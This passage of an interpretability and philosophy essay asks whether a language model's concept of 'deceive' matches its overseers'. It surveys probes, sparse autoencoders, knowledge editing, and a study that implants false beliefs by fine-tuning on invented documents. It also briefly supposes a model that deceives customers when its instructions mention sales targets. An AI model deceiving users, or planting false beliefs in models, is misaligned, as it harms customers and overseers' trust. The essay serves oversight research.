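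They also looked for a causal link inside the networks, where early layers might represent the parts and later layers combine them. In the layers, the classes became distinguishable only after the parts did, and with about the accuracy expected from combining the parts. But the errors on individual pictures didn't match. If a probe mistook a dax's ovals for rectangles, a classifier at the same layer should have called the picture a blick, since the two classes differ only in shape. The agreement was weak until the final layer, except perhaps in one network. This doesn't rule out a link, because a probe and a classifier that both had to guess the shape would often guess differently.

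### The parts of a sentence in six language models

In August 2026, Zhang and McCoy looked for parts in language models using 29,645 sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", with 77 occupations and five verbs. They took one vector per sentence from each of six models. Three were embedding models, like those that Jha and colleagues studied. The other three were ordinary language models, and for these they took the activation at the final full stop. Earlier work had found that this activation carries information about the preceding sentence.

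They treated words as fillers, and subject, verb and object as slots, and then fitted a tensor product to the vectors. Their approximation of a vector $h$ is

$$\hat h = W\,\mathrm{vec}\Big(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Big) + b,$$

where "vec" writes the grid of numbers as one long list and $W$ and $b$ translate it into the model's own coordinates. The fit had to learn the filler vectors, the slot vectors and the translation. To measure its success they used $R^2$, the share of the variation in the vectors that the approximation captures on new sentences, which is 1 for a perfect fit.

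They could calculate probes from the fit without further training. Each probe undoes the translation, unbinds a slot and compares the result with the filler vectors. The calculated probe for subjects was right every time on EmbeddingGemma and 90 percent of the time on ModernBERT, compared with 99 percent for a trained probe. They also calculated autoencoder features, one for each pairing of a word with a slot, such as "actor as subject". The table compares these with the features of an ordinary sparse autoencoder. The score is the probability that a feature is more active on a sentence that contains its pairing than on one that doesn't.

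| Model | $R^2$ of the fit | Score of calculated features | Score of ordinary autoencoder features |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | 0.94 | 99.8% | 72.5% |
| EmbeddingGemma | 0.92 | 100.0% | 92.6% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.90 | 99.5% | 80.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.71 | 94.9% | 94.1% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0.64 | 99.3% | 94.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.74 | 99.9% | 97.9% |

The task was harder for the ordinary autoencoders, because their training didn't specify which pairings to find. The fit is not as good for the language models as for the embedding models, perhaps because the language models weren't trained to summarise a sentence in the activation at its full stop.

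Zhang and McCoy suggest that the probes for subjects and objects may draw on the same filler vectors. That would make "actor" a shared part of "actor as subject" and "actor as object", which is what Fodor and Pylyshyn said was missing from networks with features like "Ana-as-deceiver". But the fit alone doesn't show that the two share a part. With only 82 words and at least 128 numbers in each filler vector, the translation $W$ can turn "actor as subject" and "actor as object" into two unrelated vectors. The fit, the probes and the features could all work equally well on a model that treated every pairing as an atom.

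In a more informative experiment, Zhang and McCoy fitted the model without any sentences that had certain words in certain slots. For example, the fitting data included "professor" as an object but never as a subject. They then used the fit to predict the vectors for sentences with the missing pairings. The average $R^2$ across the three embedding models was 0.951, compared with 0.973 for new sentences without those pairings. If "professor as subject" were an atom unrelated to "professor as object", sentences with professors as objects would not have helped predict it. The score somewhat overstates how well the fit predicted the missing pairing, since it also reflects the verb and the other noun, but it would have fallen much further if the fit had been wrong about that pairing.

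The two slots might still share only the word "professor" and not the concept, because some trace of the word's first-layer vector may survive. One test would be to fit the filler on English sentences and try it on French ones.

### Swapping one actor for a linguist

Zhang and McCoy also tested whether the structure affects what the three language models write. They gave a model the text "the actor will see the student. the student will be seen by the", which it should complete with "actor". Ordinary activation patching would copy an activation from a run about a linguist into the run about the actor. Zhang and McCoy replaced one of these runs with a calculation. They fitted a tensor product at every layer, and used it to predict the difference between the two activations:

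$$W\big((f_{\text{linguist}} - f_{\text{actor}}) \otimes r_{\text{subject}}\big).$$

They compared the calculated patches with ordinary ones at every layer and position in the text. The effects on the answer had a correlation of at least 0.9998 in all three models. Using a calculated patch is close to the intervention that would show that a filler is a cause, because the calculated change concerns only who fills the subject slot, and the model's answer changes accordingly.

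However, the result supports less than the correlation suggests. In early layers, patching works at the subject word, which is the only word that differs between the two texts. In late layers, it works at the last token, where the model is about to write its answer. In both places, the patch may do little more than swap one word for another. The evidence would be stronger if changing a vector that summarised the whole sentence also changed other answers, such as whom the student might recognise later. We would also expect these patching results if "linguist as subject" and "actor as subject" were atoms, since the difference between two atoms would have the same effect.

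All these results for language models come from one sentence pattern, but real text has subordinate clauses, pronouns and sentences with no object. Zhang and McCoy also chose the slots themselves, so that they could study how the models represent the words without first discovering what the models represent. Different slots might also have given a good fit.

The results are about the parts of sentences. Each occupation has a single filler vector, so the fit doesn't show whether the vector for "actor" has parts such as "person" and "performs". Fodor could accept every number in the table and still hold that "actor" is an atom. To find out whether it has parts, researchers have to analyze the filler vector itself.

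### Features that split and features that hide

Sparse autoencoders seem better suited to single concepts, because they break an activation into features without being told what to look for. But when the dictionary has room for more features, one feature often splits into several narrower ones, as when a feature for mathematics splits into features for algebra and geometry. This divides a category into kinds rather than a concept into parts. For example, poodles are a kind of dog, but the concept "poodle" isn't part of the concept "dog", although "dog" may be part of "poodle".

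Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, show that larger dictionaries also have features for things that smaller ones miss. They took features from a large dictionary and added them to a smaller one for the same model. Features that improved the smaller dictionary's reconstructions carried new information, while those that made them worse duplicated information it already had. When they compared dictionaries of 768 and 1,536 features for the language model GPT-2, 657 features of the larger one, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure", had no close match in the smaller. So if an overseer finds no feature for "false belief", her dictionary may be too small.

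A larger dictionary won't always help, because a feature can also fail to be active when it should be. This happens with concepts that might contain one another. Suppose a model represents "animal" as $(1, 0)$ and adds $(0, 1)$ when the animal is a cat, so that a cat is $(1, 1)$ and "animal" is part of "cat". An autoencoder could represent a cat with two features, one for each direction, each with a strength of 1. It could also use a single feature in the direction $(0.71, 0.71)$, with a strength of 1.41. Both give a perfect reconstruction, but the penalty that keeps features sparse is proportional to the total strength, which is 2 for the pair and 1.41 for the single feature. Training therefore favours an "animal" feature that is active for dogs and horses but not for cats.

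Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, call this absorption because the narrower feature absorbs the broader one. They demonstrated it with artificial data made from four known directions. The autoencoder recovered all four when they occurred independently, but when one occurred only together with another, it merged the two as described above.

They found the same thing in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, when they asked it for the first letters of words. One autoencoder had a feature that was active on most words beginning with S, but not on "short". A separate feature for "short" was active instead. To find out whether this feature carried the information about the letter, Chanin and colleagues did the following:

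1. They switched off the feature for "short", and the model became much less inclined to give the right letter.
2. They removed from that feature the direction that a linear probe had found for "starts with S".
3. They switched off what remained of the feature, and this no longer had a significant effect on the answer.

The model's activations for "short" contained a direction for the letter S, and the model used it. But anyone who looked only at which features were active would have concluded that the direction was missing. Absorption occurred in every autoencoder that Chanin and colleagues tested, including hundreds that other researchers had published. It was more common in autoencoders with larger dictionaries and in those with fewer active features.

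This makes it harder to test whether "deceive" contains "false belief" by checking that the second is active whenever the first is. If "false belief" always accompanies "deceive", an autoencoder's training rewards it for leaving its "false belief" feature off in those cases and merging the direction into "deceive". A probe direction is safer for this purpose, provided it passes the other tests, because a probe's training doesn't reward it for missing such cases.

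### Whether Einstein contains Germany

Leask and colleagues tried to break features into parts. Each feature in a dictionary has a direction, and they trained a second autoencoder to reconstruct 49,152 such directions in GPT-2 as sums of simpler ones. The second autoencoder had 2,304 features and used about four for each direction. A feature for Albert Einstein broke up into features for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that start with a capital E. One for rugby broke up into features for sports, words that start with R, references to Ireland and a few others.

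The second autoencoder accounted for only 55 percent of the variation in the directions. To check that the parts made sense, Leask and colleagues gave a language model descriptions of the parts of one feature and asked which of five features they came from. It was right 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent by chance. But the other four features were chosen at random, so the model could often have identified the right one even from a vague description. Joshi and colleagues also note that automatic descriptions of features can score well even when the structure they describe is random.

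Whether such parts belong to the model or to the method depends partly on where the original feature came from. Leask and colleagues give the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have a feature for each of the six. A dictionary with nine features could instead have one for every combination, such as "blue square". The penalty favours this solution because each picture needs only one active feature instead of two, even though the network has no unit for "blue square". Breaking that feature into "blue" and "square" would then reveal the network's own parts, and the compound would be a product of the method.

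Leask and colleagues found some evidence that this happens in GPT-2. The simpler directions were similar to those in ordinary dictionaries of about the same size, and replacing each one with its closest match made the reconstructions only slightly worse. The parts are therefore not peculiar to the second autoencoder. But both methods favour sums with few terms, so their agreement doesn't show that the model itself uses this division. Paulo and Belrose also found that training the same kind of autoencoder twice on the same activations can give rather different features.

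Zhang and McCoy's results add a different reason for caution. For their sentences, a dictionary can have one feature for "actor as subject" and another for "actor as object" without showing that the two are related. If the embedding models use the same filler in both, as the experiment with missing pairings suggests, the dictionary reconstructs the embeddings accurately but leaves out their structure. So a feature that looks like an atom may have parts, and one that looks like a compound may exist only because of the penalty.

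The letter S in "short" is a better example of a part that belongs to the model, because removing it changed what the model could do. Someone could test the concept of Einstein in a similar way, by removing the direction for Germany from the activations and asking the model about him. The direction would pass every test in this section if the model could no longer answer where he was born but could still answer that he developed the theory of relativity, and if the direction was the same for other Germans.

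It still wouldn't follow that "Germany" is part of the concept "Einstein". Someone can think about Einstein without knowing that he was German, and learning this gives them a new belief about him, not a new concept. A vector may store a model's beliefs about a thing, and even the spelling of its name, alongside whatever defines the concept. An intervention can show that a direction is there and that the model uses it. But to say which directions are parts of the concept, we would have to separate meaning from belief, which Quine doubted anyone could do.

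The overseer may not need to decide whether "false belief" is a part of "deceive" in Fodor's sense. If removing "false belief" from a model's representation of "deceive" left the model able to identify who deceived whom but not what the victim got wrong, she would have learned something important about how the model understands deception.

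## What experiments can show about roles

The theory-role account predicts that removing a part of "deceive" will have effects, but it also makes a further prediction. If "deceive" is defined by its place in a theory, then changing what a model accepts about deception should also change its inferences with related concepts. Suppose a model comes to accept that a clerk deceived a customer by leaving a refund deadline out of his answer. Without further training, it should conclude that the customer believed something false, that she has reason to trust the company less, and that the clerk can't truthfully say he has never deceived anyone.

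Atomists would expect much the same, because they deny only that such inferences make the concept what it is. So this kind of test can't show by itself which view is right. It can show whether a model's states have connected roles at all. On the theory-role account, a model without such connections wouldn't have the concept, however well a probe worked.

### Editing a fact and checking its consequences

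Researchers first ran such tests to evaluate knowledge editing, which changes one fact by making a small, calculated change to a model's weights. Several groups developed it because models contain outdated facts and retraining them is expensive. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) tested whether editing a fact also changes the facts that follow from it. For example, if an edit makes Jack Depp the son of Johnny Depp, the model should also say that Jack is Lily-Rose Depp's brother.

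They built a collection of 4,000 edits with about 19 to 27 test questions for each. Some questions had answers that followed from the edit, alone or together with another fact. Others checked that the model still remembered facts the edit shouldn't affect. For example, giving the musician Prince a new sibling shouldn't change who his mother was. They counted only edits that worked, and only questions the model could have answered with what it already knew.

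Three editing methods averaged between 38 and 66 percent across the models. The edits carried over well to other names for the same person, but much less well to logical consequences. With ROME, one of the best-known methods, GPT-J got 54 percent of the logical consequences right for randomly chosen facts, but under 6 percent for facts about popular subjects. Popular subjects, meaning those with heavily viewed Wikipedia pages, have more facts connected to them. After ROME edits, GPT-2 also gave only 38 percent correct answers about facts that shouldn't have changed, so the edits often spread to the wrong places.

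Cohen and colleagues also tested the models without changing their weights, by starting the question with "Imagine that" and the new fact. On the random facts, the average for a small Llama model rose from 49 percent with ROME to 83 percent with this method, so the model could evidently draw many of the inferences when the prompt included the new fact. ROME had changed its answer to one question without changing whatever those inferences depend on. ROME's results therefore don't show that these models had no connected roles.

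These models and editing methods are old, and later studies came closer to testing concepts. In *TAXI*, Powell, Gerych and Hartvigsen (2024) made 976 edits to Llama 2, each changing the category something belongs to. They then asked the model multiple-choice questions about properties that the edits never mentioned. For instance, after an edit that turns a cobra into a dog, the model should say that cobras bark. Nineteen people answered a sample of the same questions after being told to imagine the change.

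| | Fine-tuning | ROME | "Imagine" prompt | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the new category | 98% | 78% | 100% | not tested |
| Gets properties right that should change | 23% | 43% | 47% | 86% |
| Gets properties right that should stay the same | 73% | 76% | 91% | 91% |

Fine-tuning scored about 25 percent on the properties that should change, no better than guessing. This result counts against taking the sentence "a cobra is a type of dog" as evidence of what the model accepts about cobras.

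*TAXI* moves cobras into the concept "dog" and keeps the concept itself fixed. *Editing Conceptual Knowledge for Large Language Models* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2024) instead replaces the definition of each of 452 concepts with that of another, and tests whether the model still classifies the old examples under the concept. If an edit defines "publisher" as "very tall building", Victoria University Press should no longer be a publisher. After fine-tuning, the model Mistral 7B reproduced every new definition, but the measure of change in the concepts' examples stayed at zero. The best result on that measure was about 36 percent, for an editing method applied to Llama 2. *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing* (2024) also found that after ROME changed a definition, the model still recognised most of the old examples.

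A definition that a model can recite but doesn't use is probably not part of the concept's role. However, it's unclear what success would have shown. A person who agreed to call only very tall buildings "publishers" would be using the word for another concept she already had, without changing her concept of a publisher.

### Why an edit can spread without inference

Even when an edit spreads to the right places, the model may not have inferred anything. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) proposes that ripple effects come mainly from correlations among a model's representations. We can see how this might happen in a simplified version of an edit like ROME's. Let $k$ be the vector for the input we want to edit and $v$ the change we want in the output. We add the product of the two to a weight matrix $W$, so that $W' = W + v k^{\top}$. For any other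 input $k'$, the output then changes by

$$W'k' - Wk' = (k \cdot k')\, v .$$

If the vectors for "deceive", "lie" and "refund" are $(1, 0)$, $(0.96, 0.28)$ and $(0, 1)$, an edit to "deceive" changes the output for "lie" 96 percent as much as the output for "deceive", and doesn't change the output for "refund". This is the wrong pattern if the edit was supposed to make the model accept that silence can deceive. That claim implies nothing about lying, because a lie requires an assertion, but it does imply that a clerk who keeps quiet about a refund deadline may be deceiving the customer.

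A good test therefore needs both questions about dissimilar things whose answers follow from the edit and questions about similar things whose answers don't. Researchers are still working on the problem. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) cites a 2026 study by Manit Baser and colleagues on predicting ripple effects from how entangled a model's representations are.

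### Implanting a belief more deeply

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried to give Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger model, false beliefs that would behave like its ordinary ones. They chose 24 claims, ranging from plausible news to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. For each, they wrote several paragraphs about a world in which the claim was true and tried three ways of getting the model to believe it:

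1. They put the claim in the model's standing instructions, using the most effective of 20 persuasive versions.
2. They broke the description into single sentences and edited the weights with a newer method, AlphaEdit.
3. They fine-tuned the model on 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks, that supported the claim. They mixed these with as many ordinary web pages.

To see how far the beliefs generalised, they gave the model tasks that depended on a claim without mentioning it. One claim was that people usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The model had to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly its ovens wear out. The instructions and the documents both influenced its answers to questions like these. AlphaEdit mostly failed, often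 changing one consequence of a claim but not the others.

Slocum and colleagues then challenged the beliefs. They told the model that someone had just fine-tuned it on something false and that it should answer from first principles. They also had it look for errors in a text that assumed the claim, and had a second model argue against the claim over four turns. The model often abandoned beliefs that came from instructions but usually kept those that came from documents, unless the claim was absurd. In a separate experiment on Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before it answers, longer reasoning made little difference.

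The model used the inverse cube law of gravity to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. This makes it hard to say, on the theory-role account, what the model accepts about gravity, because it draws one set of conclusions from the law in one task and the opposite in another.

The third set of tests applied a linear probe to the model's internal activations. The probe, trained on ordinary true and false statements, usually classified the implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. It did this for claims from documents and also for claims from instructions, even though the model readily gave up the claims from instructions. So a probe can classify a claim as true even if the claim doesn't have the role of a settled belief.

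For a stricter test, they implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model and trained probes specifically to tell false from true. The probes caught most of the false claims, missing only the most plausible ones implanted through documents, including every claim about events after the model's original training and three of the five about earlier events. The model may still believe some of the claims that the probes caught. The invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probes may have been detecting that difference.

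These results are much better evidence of connected roles than the earlier edits were. However, the documents also described some of each claim's implications, and Slocum and colleagues found that varied documents were a main reason the beliefs generalised. Some of what looks like inference could therefore be recall. When the model trained on the gravity claim changed its estimate of how likely we are to find planets around other stars, it probably inferred the change, but only a search of the documents could confirm this. An overseer who used the method to teach a model that omissions deceive should leave some of the consequences out of the documents and test only those.

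### When an internal state counts as a belief

The editing studies assume that a model accepts things, and infer what it accepts mostly from its answers. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, set out four requirements for an internal state to count as a belief, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: what we read from the state is mostly true on subjects where we would expect the model to have true beliefs.
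- Coherence: the readings are consistent with one another, also for negations, combinations and rephrasings.
- Uniformity: the same method of reading the state works on different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- Use: the model relies on the state, in a way appropriate to belief, to decide what to output.

Accuracy alone is too weak a test of whether a probe tracks truth, because other properties can coincide with truth on a set of well-established facts. In earlier work by Herrmann and Levinstein, probes that were over 80 percent accurate on simple statements were only 40 to 60 percent accurate on statements with "not".

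Coherence is a test of role because it concerns how states depend on one another. If a model gives "the clerk deceived her" a probability of 0.9, it should give "the clerk did not deceive her" 0.1. This rule would still hold if the two numbers were swapped, so it doesn't settle which end of the scale means "true". Combined statements can settle it, because "the clerk deceived her and it rained" can't be more probable than either half, and swapping the ends of the scale would break that rule. But Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a state that tracked truth in some fictional world would satisfy every such rule. This is another form of Newman's problem, and they need accuracy to connect the pattern to the actual world.

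Use is a test of a state's role because it concerns what the state leads to. In one of Herrmann and Levinstein's examples, a model recommends taking an umbrella in the rain. A researcher then pushes the state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" toward "false". If the model then recommends a newspaper instead, it was using that state as a belief. If the state had only affected whether the model said "true", the recommendation would not have changed. The test is harder to apply to deception because what a model does with a belief also depends on its goal. A model trying to be honest and one trying to deceive may both need an accurate belief about what a customer already knows.

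Herrmann and Levinstein deliberately don't specify what coherence requires of a model's beliefs while training changes its weights. Almost every editing study involves such changes. If a model contradicts what it said before fine-tuning, its beliefs may have changed rather than been inconsistent.

These requirements apply to beliefs, whereas a feature for a single concept isn't true or false by itself. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, apply related standards to features. They draw on philosophers who require that a representation help cause the relevant behaviour and that this causal role explain the system's success. Their main example is a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When researchers set the feature to ten times its usual maximum,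 the model described itself as the bridge.

The experiment supports Beckmann and Queloz's conclusion that the feature is more than a passive correlate, but it shows only a small part of the feature's role. A state that just made the model more likely to talk about the bridge could have produced the same answer. A more informative experiment would activate the feature at a normal strength in a story about an unnamed bridge and test whether the model concludes that the bridge is in California and that ships pass under it.

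### Weekdays on a circle

Weekdays are a good case for the theory-role account, since there is little more to being Tuesday than coming after Monday and before Wednesday. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) found that several language models arrange the weekdays, and likewise the months, in order around a circle in their activations. A single direction can't represent a circle, so Engels and colleagues looked for groups of autoencoder features with similar directions that together span a plane.

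They then tested whether the models compute with the circles, using prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". If we number the days from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday, day $\alpha$ belongs at the point

$$\big(\cos(2\pi\alpha/7),\; \sin(2\pi\alpha/7)\big).$$

Monday is at $(1, 0)$ and Thursday at about $(-0.90, 0.43)$. The intervention works as follows:

1. Find the plane with the circle in the activation at "Monday".
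2. Move the model's point in that plane from Monday's position to Thursday's.
3. Replace the rest of the activation with its average over all the prompts, so that no other trace of Monday affects the answer.
4. Let the later layers finish, and check whether "Saturday" has become more likely and "Wednesday" less.

In the early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, changing only the part of the activation that represents the days of the week as a circle had almost as much effect as replacing the whole activation. This shows that the circle affects the models' output. Mistral also placed "very late on Monday" a little further toward Tuesday on the circle.

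However, GPT-2 also has the circles, and it can't do the task. It got 8 of the 49 weekday problems and 10 of the 144 month problems right, which is no better than guessing. Llama 3 8B got 29 and 143. Having the circles evidently isn't enough for a model to be able to count forward from Monday.

Models don't have to count by moving around the circle, either. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) examined how a later Llama model, Llama-3.1-8B, works out what month is six months after August. The model represents August on a circle, but it finds the answer by treating August as 8, adding 6 to get 14, and converting 14 to February. The addition happens around layer 18, at the last token of the question. A circle for the answer doesn't reliably appear there until layers 22 to 25.

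The best evidence comes from swapping activations between tasks. When Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant part of the activation from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they copied it from a question about August into a sum, the model tended to answer 14. This worked in over 60 percent of cases, counting answers of 114 as successes. The same 28 neurons contribute to the additions for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary numbers. On some questions that the model got wrong, such as which month is twenty months after October, it had often computed the right sum, 30, but failed to convert it into a month.

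This finding is consistent with what Engels and colleagues observed. Moving the point for August would still change the answer, because later layers need information about which month the question is about. But the finding counts against inferring the computation from the shape, and against their suggestion that the circles are the basic units of the computation, at least in this model.

A position on a circle therefore encodes a role, but the rest of the model has to give it that role. Seven evenly spaced points can be rotated in seven ways, with or without a reflection, so there are 14 ways to match them to the days without changing any distance. We can't tell from the circle alone which point is Monday or which direction is forward. That depends on which words activate each point and what later layers do with it. If later layers counted backwards, the same circle would have a different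 role. In Llama-3.1-8B, the inference from "six months after August" to "February" depends on addition, which isn't specific to months.

How a model encodes a concept can still constrain the concept's role. A model that gave Monday and Tuesday the same point, and represented them nowhere else, couldn't draw different conclusions about them. But finding a shape in which "deceive", "lie" and "mislead" have sensible positions wouldn't be enough to show that "deceive" has the same role in the model as in human thinking.

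### Four experiments on "deceive"

An overseer could compare the views by running four experiments on the same model. In the stories she uses, she would separately vary whether a speaker intends to mislead, whether he says anything false, and whether the listener ends up with a false belief.

First, she would fit a probe for "false belief" to stories about honest mistakes and apply it to the sentence "deceiving is wrong", which doesn't prompt the model to think about a particular victim. Second, she would remove the direction the probe found. Third, she would use invented documents to teach the model that people trust someone more after learning that he deceived them. Fourth, she would retrain a neighbouring concept, "lie", without mentioning deception, so that it also covers innocent false statements.

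| Experiment | "Deceive" is its place in a theory | "Deceive" has "false belief" as a part | "Deceive" is an atom | Outcomes all three can accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a part | "False belief" appears when the model has reason to infer it | It appears whenever "deceive" does | No prediction | It appears in stories where someone is fooled |
| Remove a part | Inferences that depend on false belief fail, and others may survive | The model can no longer represent "deceive" as a whole | "Deceive" can still apply to the same acts | The model gets worse at saying what the victim got wrong |
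| Edit a linked belief | Inferences about apologies, promises and reputations change in step, and so does the role of "deceive" | Inferences change, but "false belief" stays in "deceive" | Inferences change, but the concept doesn't | The model expects deceivers to gain trust |
| Retrain a neighbouring concept | "Deceive" changes wherever its role depended on "lie" | "Deceive" stays the same unless "lie" is a part of it | "Deceive" can stay the same | Answers that use both words change |

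The last column is long because all three views allow for inference. Only some results would favour one view over another. If "false belief" were always present at "deceive", even when the task didn't call for it, and removing it left the model unable to tell deceiving from persuading, that would favour the view that the concept has parts. If it appeared only when a question called for it, and removing it disrupted only a few inferences, that would favour the view that the concept has a role but no parts. If the model still applied "deceive" to the same acts after an experimenter had removed the direction, taught it the new belief and retrained "lie", that would favour atomism, because something other than those inferences would have to fix what the concept applies to.

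The fourth experiment needs a control. "Lie" and "deceive" probably have similar representations, so retraining one may shift the other whether or not the model infers anything. The overseer could also test "fib", which is similar to "lie" but needn't change with it under the new usage, and "broken promise", which is less similar. If "deceive" shifted no more than similarity would predict, the shift wouldn't be evidence of a role.

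The third experiment would fail if the model said that deceivers gain trust but changed nothing else. Defenders of the theory-role account could keep their view by saying that the model had learned a sentence without accepting what it means, as Mistral did with its new definitions, or that it never had the concept. The account defines what it is to have a concept, not which models have one. Experiments can therefore show whether a model meets the account's standard, but they give little evidence against the standard itself.

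### Whether the concept changed or only the beliefs

Now suppose the overseer successfully teaches the model that omissions can deceive. The model applies the lesson to new cases and draws the right conclusions about trust and honesty. "Deceive" has a different role, because the model can now infer deception from omissions. A holist, an atomist and a molecularist agree about every answer and activation, but they describe the change differently. The holist says that the concept has changed, and the atomist says that the model has the same concept and a new belief. The molecularist needs to know whether the link with omissions is one of the few that define the concept.

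The descriptions "new concept" and "same concept, new belief" predict the same result for every intervention, so further experiments can't help the overseer choose between them. Joshi and colleagues compare interpreting a model to examining two iron filings that look and weigh the same, though only one has been magnetised. A magnet reveals that difference, but the overseer has no equivalent test. To choose between the descriptions, she needs a criterion for which inferences belong to the concept, and Quine doubted that anyone could give one.

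Perhaps she could choose the description that explains more. Beckmann and Queloz hold that understanding consists in grasping connections, and that the highest kind brings many facts under one principle. Their account is about when a model understands something, but we can apply the idea to whether its concepts have changed. Suppose she tests 40 inferences before and after training, and 10 of them change. If the single belief that omissions can deceive, together with the model's old inferences, predicts 9 of the 10, then "same concept, new belief" is a good explanation, because it accounts for nearly all the changes with one new belief and also explains why the other 30 inferences stayed the same.

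Now suppose the 10 changes are different. The model calls an accurate answer deceptive because it disappointed the customer, and no longer infers that anyone believed something false. A new belief about omissions explains almost none of this. We explain much more by saying that the model now uses "deceive" for whatever disappoints customers. Here it seems natural to say that the word now expresses a different concept.

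Explanatory gain therefore gives the overseer a reason to describe the two cases differently, without needing a list of analytic truths. But someone could always describe the second case as a very large mistake about deception. Burge's patient was wrong about arthritis and still had the concept, partly because he accepted his doctor's correction. The overseer could look for something similar by telling the model that a deceived person must have been misled about something. If the model withdrew its verdict on the accurate answer and corrected the related inferences on its own, "same concept, large mistake" would explain that as well. If it agreed with the sentence but went on as before, that description would explain less.

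But how much a description explains depends on what we want explained. "New concept" may be the better description for predicting the model's next answer, and "same concept" for working out whether it can still learn from people's corrections. Explanatory gain also comes in degrees, so in some cases neither description will be clearly better. A holist can accept all of this and say that the overseer has found a large change in role in one case and a small one in the other. Quine could accept it too, as good advice about translation. The better explanation shows which concept the model really has only if concepts are whatever our best explanations of thinking need them to be. That assumption may well be true, but the experiments don't show that it is.

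## Whether a model and its overseers share the concepts used in oversight

The overseer may never settle whether she changed the model's concept of deception or only its beliefs, but she may not need to. What she needs depends on how she uses the word. When she tells the model not to deceive customers, "deceive" has to refer to the same acts for both of them. When she leaves it to handle complaints alone, it also has to draw the conclusions she would draw in the cases that matter, for example that someone should call a customer if a clerk has misled them. When she only monitors the model, she might need only a measurable signal that is present when the model deceives and absent when it doesn't.

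She could have any one of these without the others. The model might sort transcripts just as she does and accept her corrections, so that its word refers to the same thing as hers, yet conclude nothing from a case of deception except that the transcript belongs in a certain folder. Another model might have a state that tracks whether a clerk's statement contradicts the company's records. As long as the records are accurate, it may draw the same conclusions she does, for instance that the customer believes something false and that somebody should correct it. But its state seems to refer to contradicting the records, so if a record is wrong and a clerk tells the customer the truth, the model will classify the clerk's statement as deceptive.

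A signal can reliably indicate deception without depending on a shared concept of it. If a model deceives customers whenever its instructions mention a sales target, and at no other time, a search for "sales target" will catch every case, even though the search has no concept of deception. Sharing the concept also doesn't guarantee detection, since an overseer shares it with her colleagues and can't always tell when they are deceiving her.

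Having the concept of deception is also different from deceiving. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) adapts a scale from research on animals. A stick insect's body misleads predators whatever the insect does. An opossum plays dead by instinct, and a dog may learn to whine at the door because whining gets it into the garden. A poker player bluffs because of what she expects her opponent to believe. Only the poker player needs anything like the concept of a false belief. A model could likewise mislead customers out of trained habit without having the concept "deceive", and a model that understands the concept very well could be honest.

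### Concepts before values

*Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) argues that an AI system can't reliably learn what people value unless it takes account of the concepts they use. In one example, an observer who sees someone standing in a bike lane, and assumes she knows what a bike lane is, might conclude that she wants a bicycle to hit her.

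Their formal version uses inverse reinforcement learning, a method of working out someone's goals from her behaviour. Let $\zeta$ be the path a person takes and $R$ the rewards she is pursuing. The observer applies Bayes' rule:

$$P(R \mid \zeta) = \frac{P(\zeta \mid R)\,P(R)}{P(\zeta)}.$$

To calculate how likely a path is given certain rewards, the observer usually assumes that the person plans with a correct picture, $T$, of what her actions will lead to. Rane and colleagues replace it with the person's own simplified picture, $\tilde T$, and infer both at once. The denominator is the same for every combination of rewards and picture, so we can leave it out and write $\propto$ for "is proportional to":

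$$P(R, \tilde T \mid \zeta) \;\propto\; P(R, \tilde T)\;P(\zeta \mid R, \tilde T).$$

In their example, Alice wants coffee and can go to a bakery or a fast-food restaurant. Suppose we watch her in three parts of a city. In one, the bakery is on the street, and she goes there. In the other two, the bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only by walking through an unlocked building, and she goes to the fast-food restaurant. Assume that she chooses the place she prefers with probability 0.95 when she thinks she can reach both, and the fast-food restaurant with probability 0.95 when she thinks she can't reach the bakery.

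| Alice prefers | Knows she can walk through | Probability of her three choices |
|---|---|---|
| Bakery | Yes | 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.002 |
| Bakery | No | 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.857 |
| Fast food | Yes | 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.045 |
| Fast food | No | 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.045 |

An observer who assumes that Alice knows about the unlocked buildings compares only the two "yes" rows and puts the probability that she prefers the bakery at 5 percent. An observer who starts by treating all four rows as equally likely puts it at about 90 percent. When Rane and colleagues simulated similar cases in small mazes, the standard method was also confident and wrong about the person's preference, while the joint method inferred it correctly.

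They also derive an upper limit on how much the choice between the two methods can matter to the observer's later performance:

$$\frac{\gamma\,|R|^{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\;\max_{s,a}\,\lVert T(\cdot \mid s,a) - \tilde T(\cdot \mid s,a)\rVert_1 .$$

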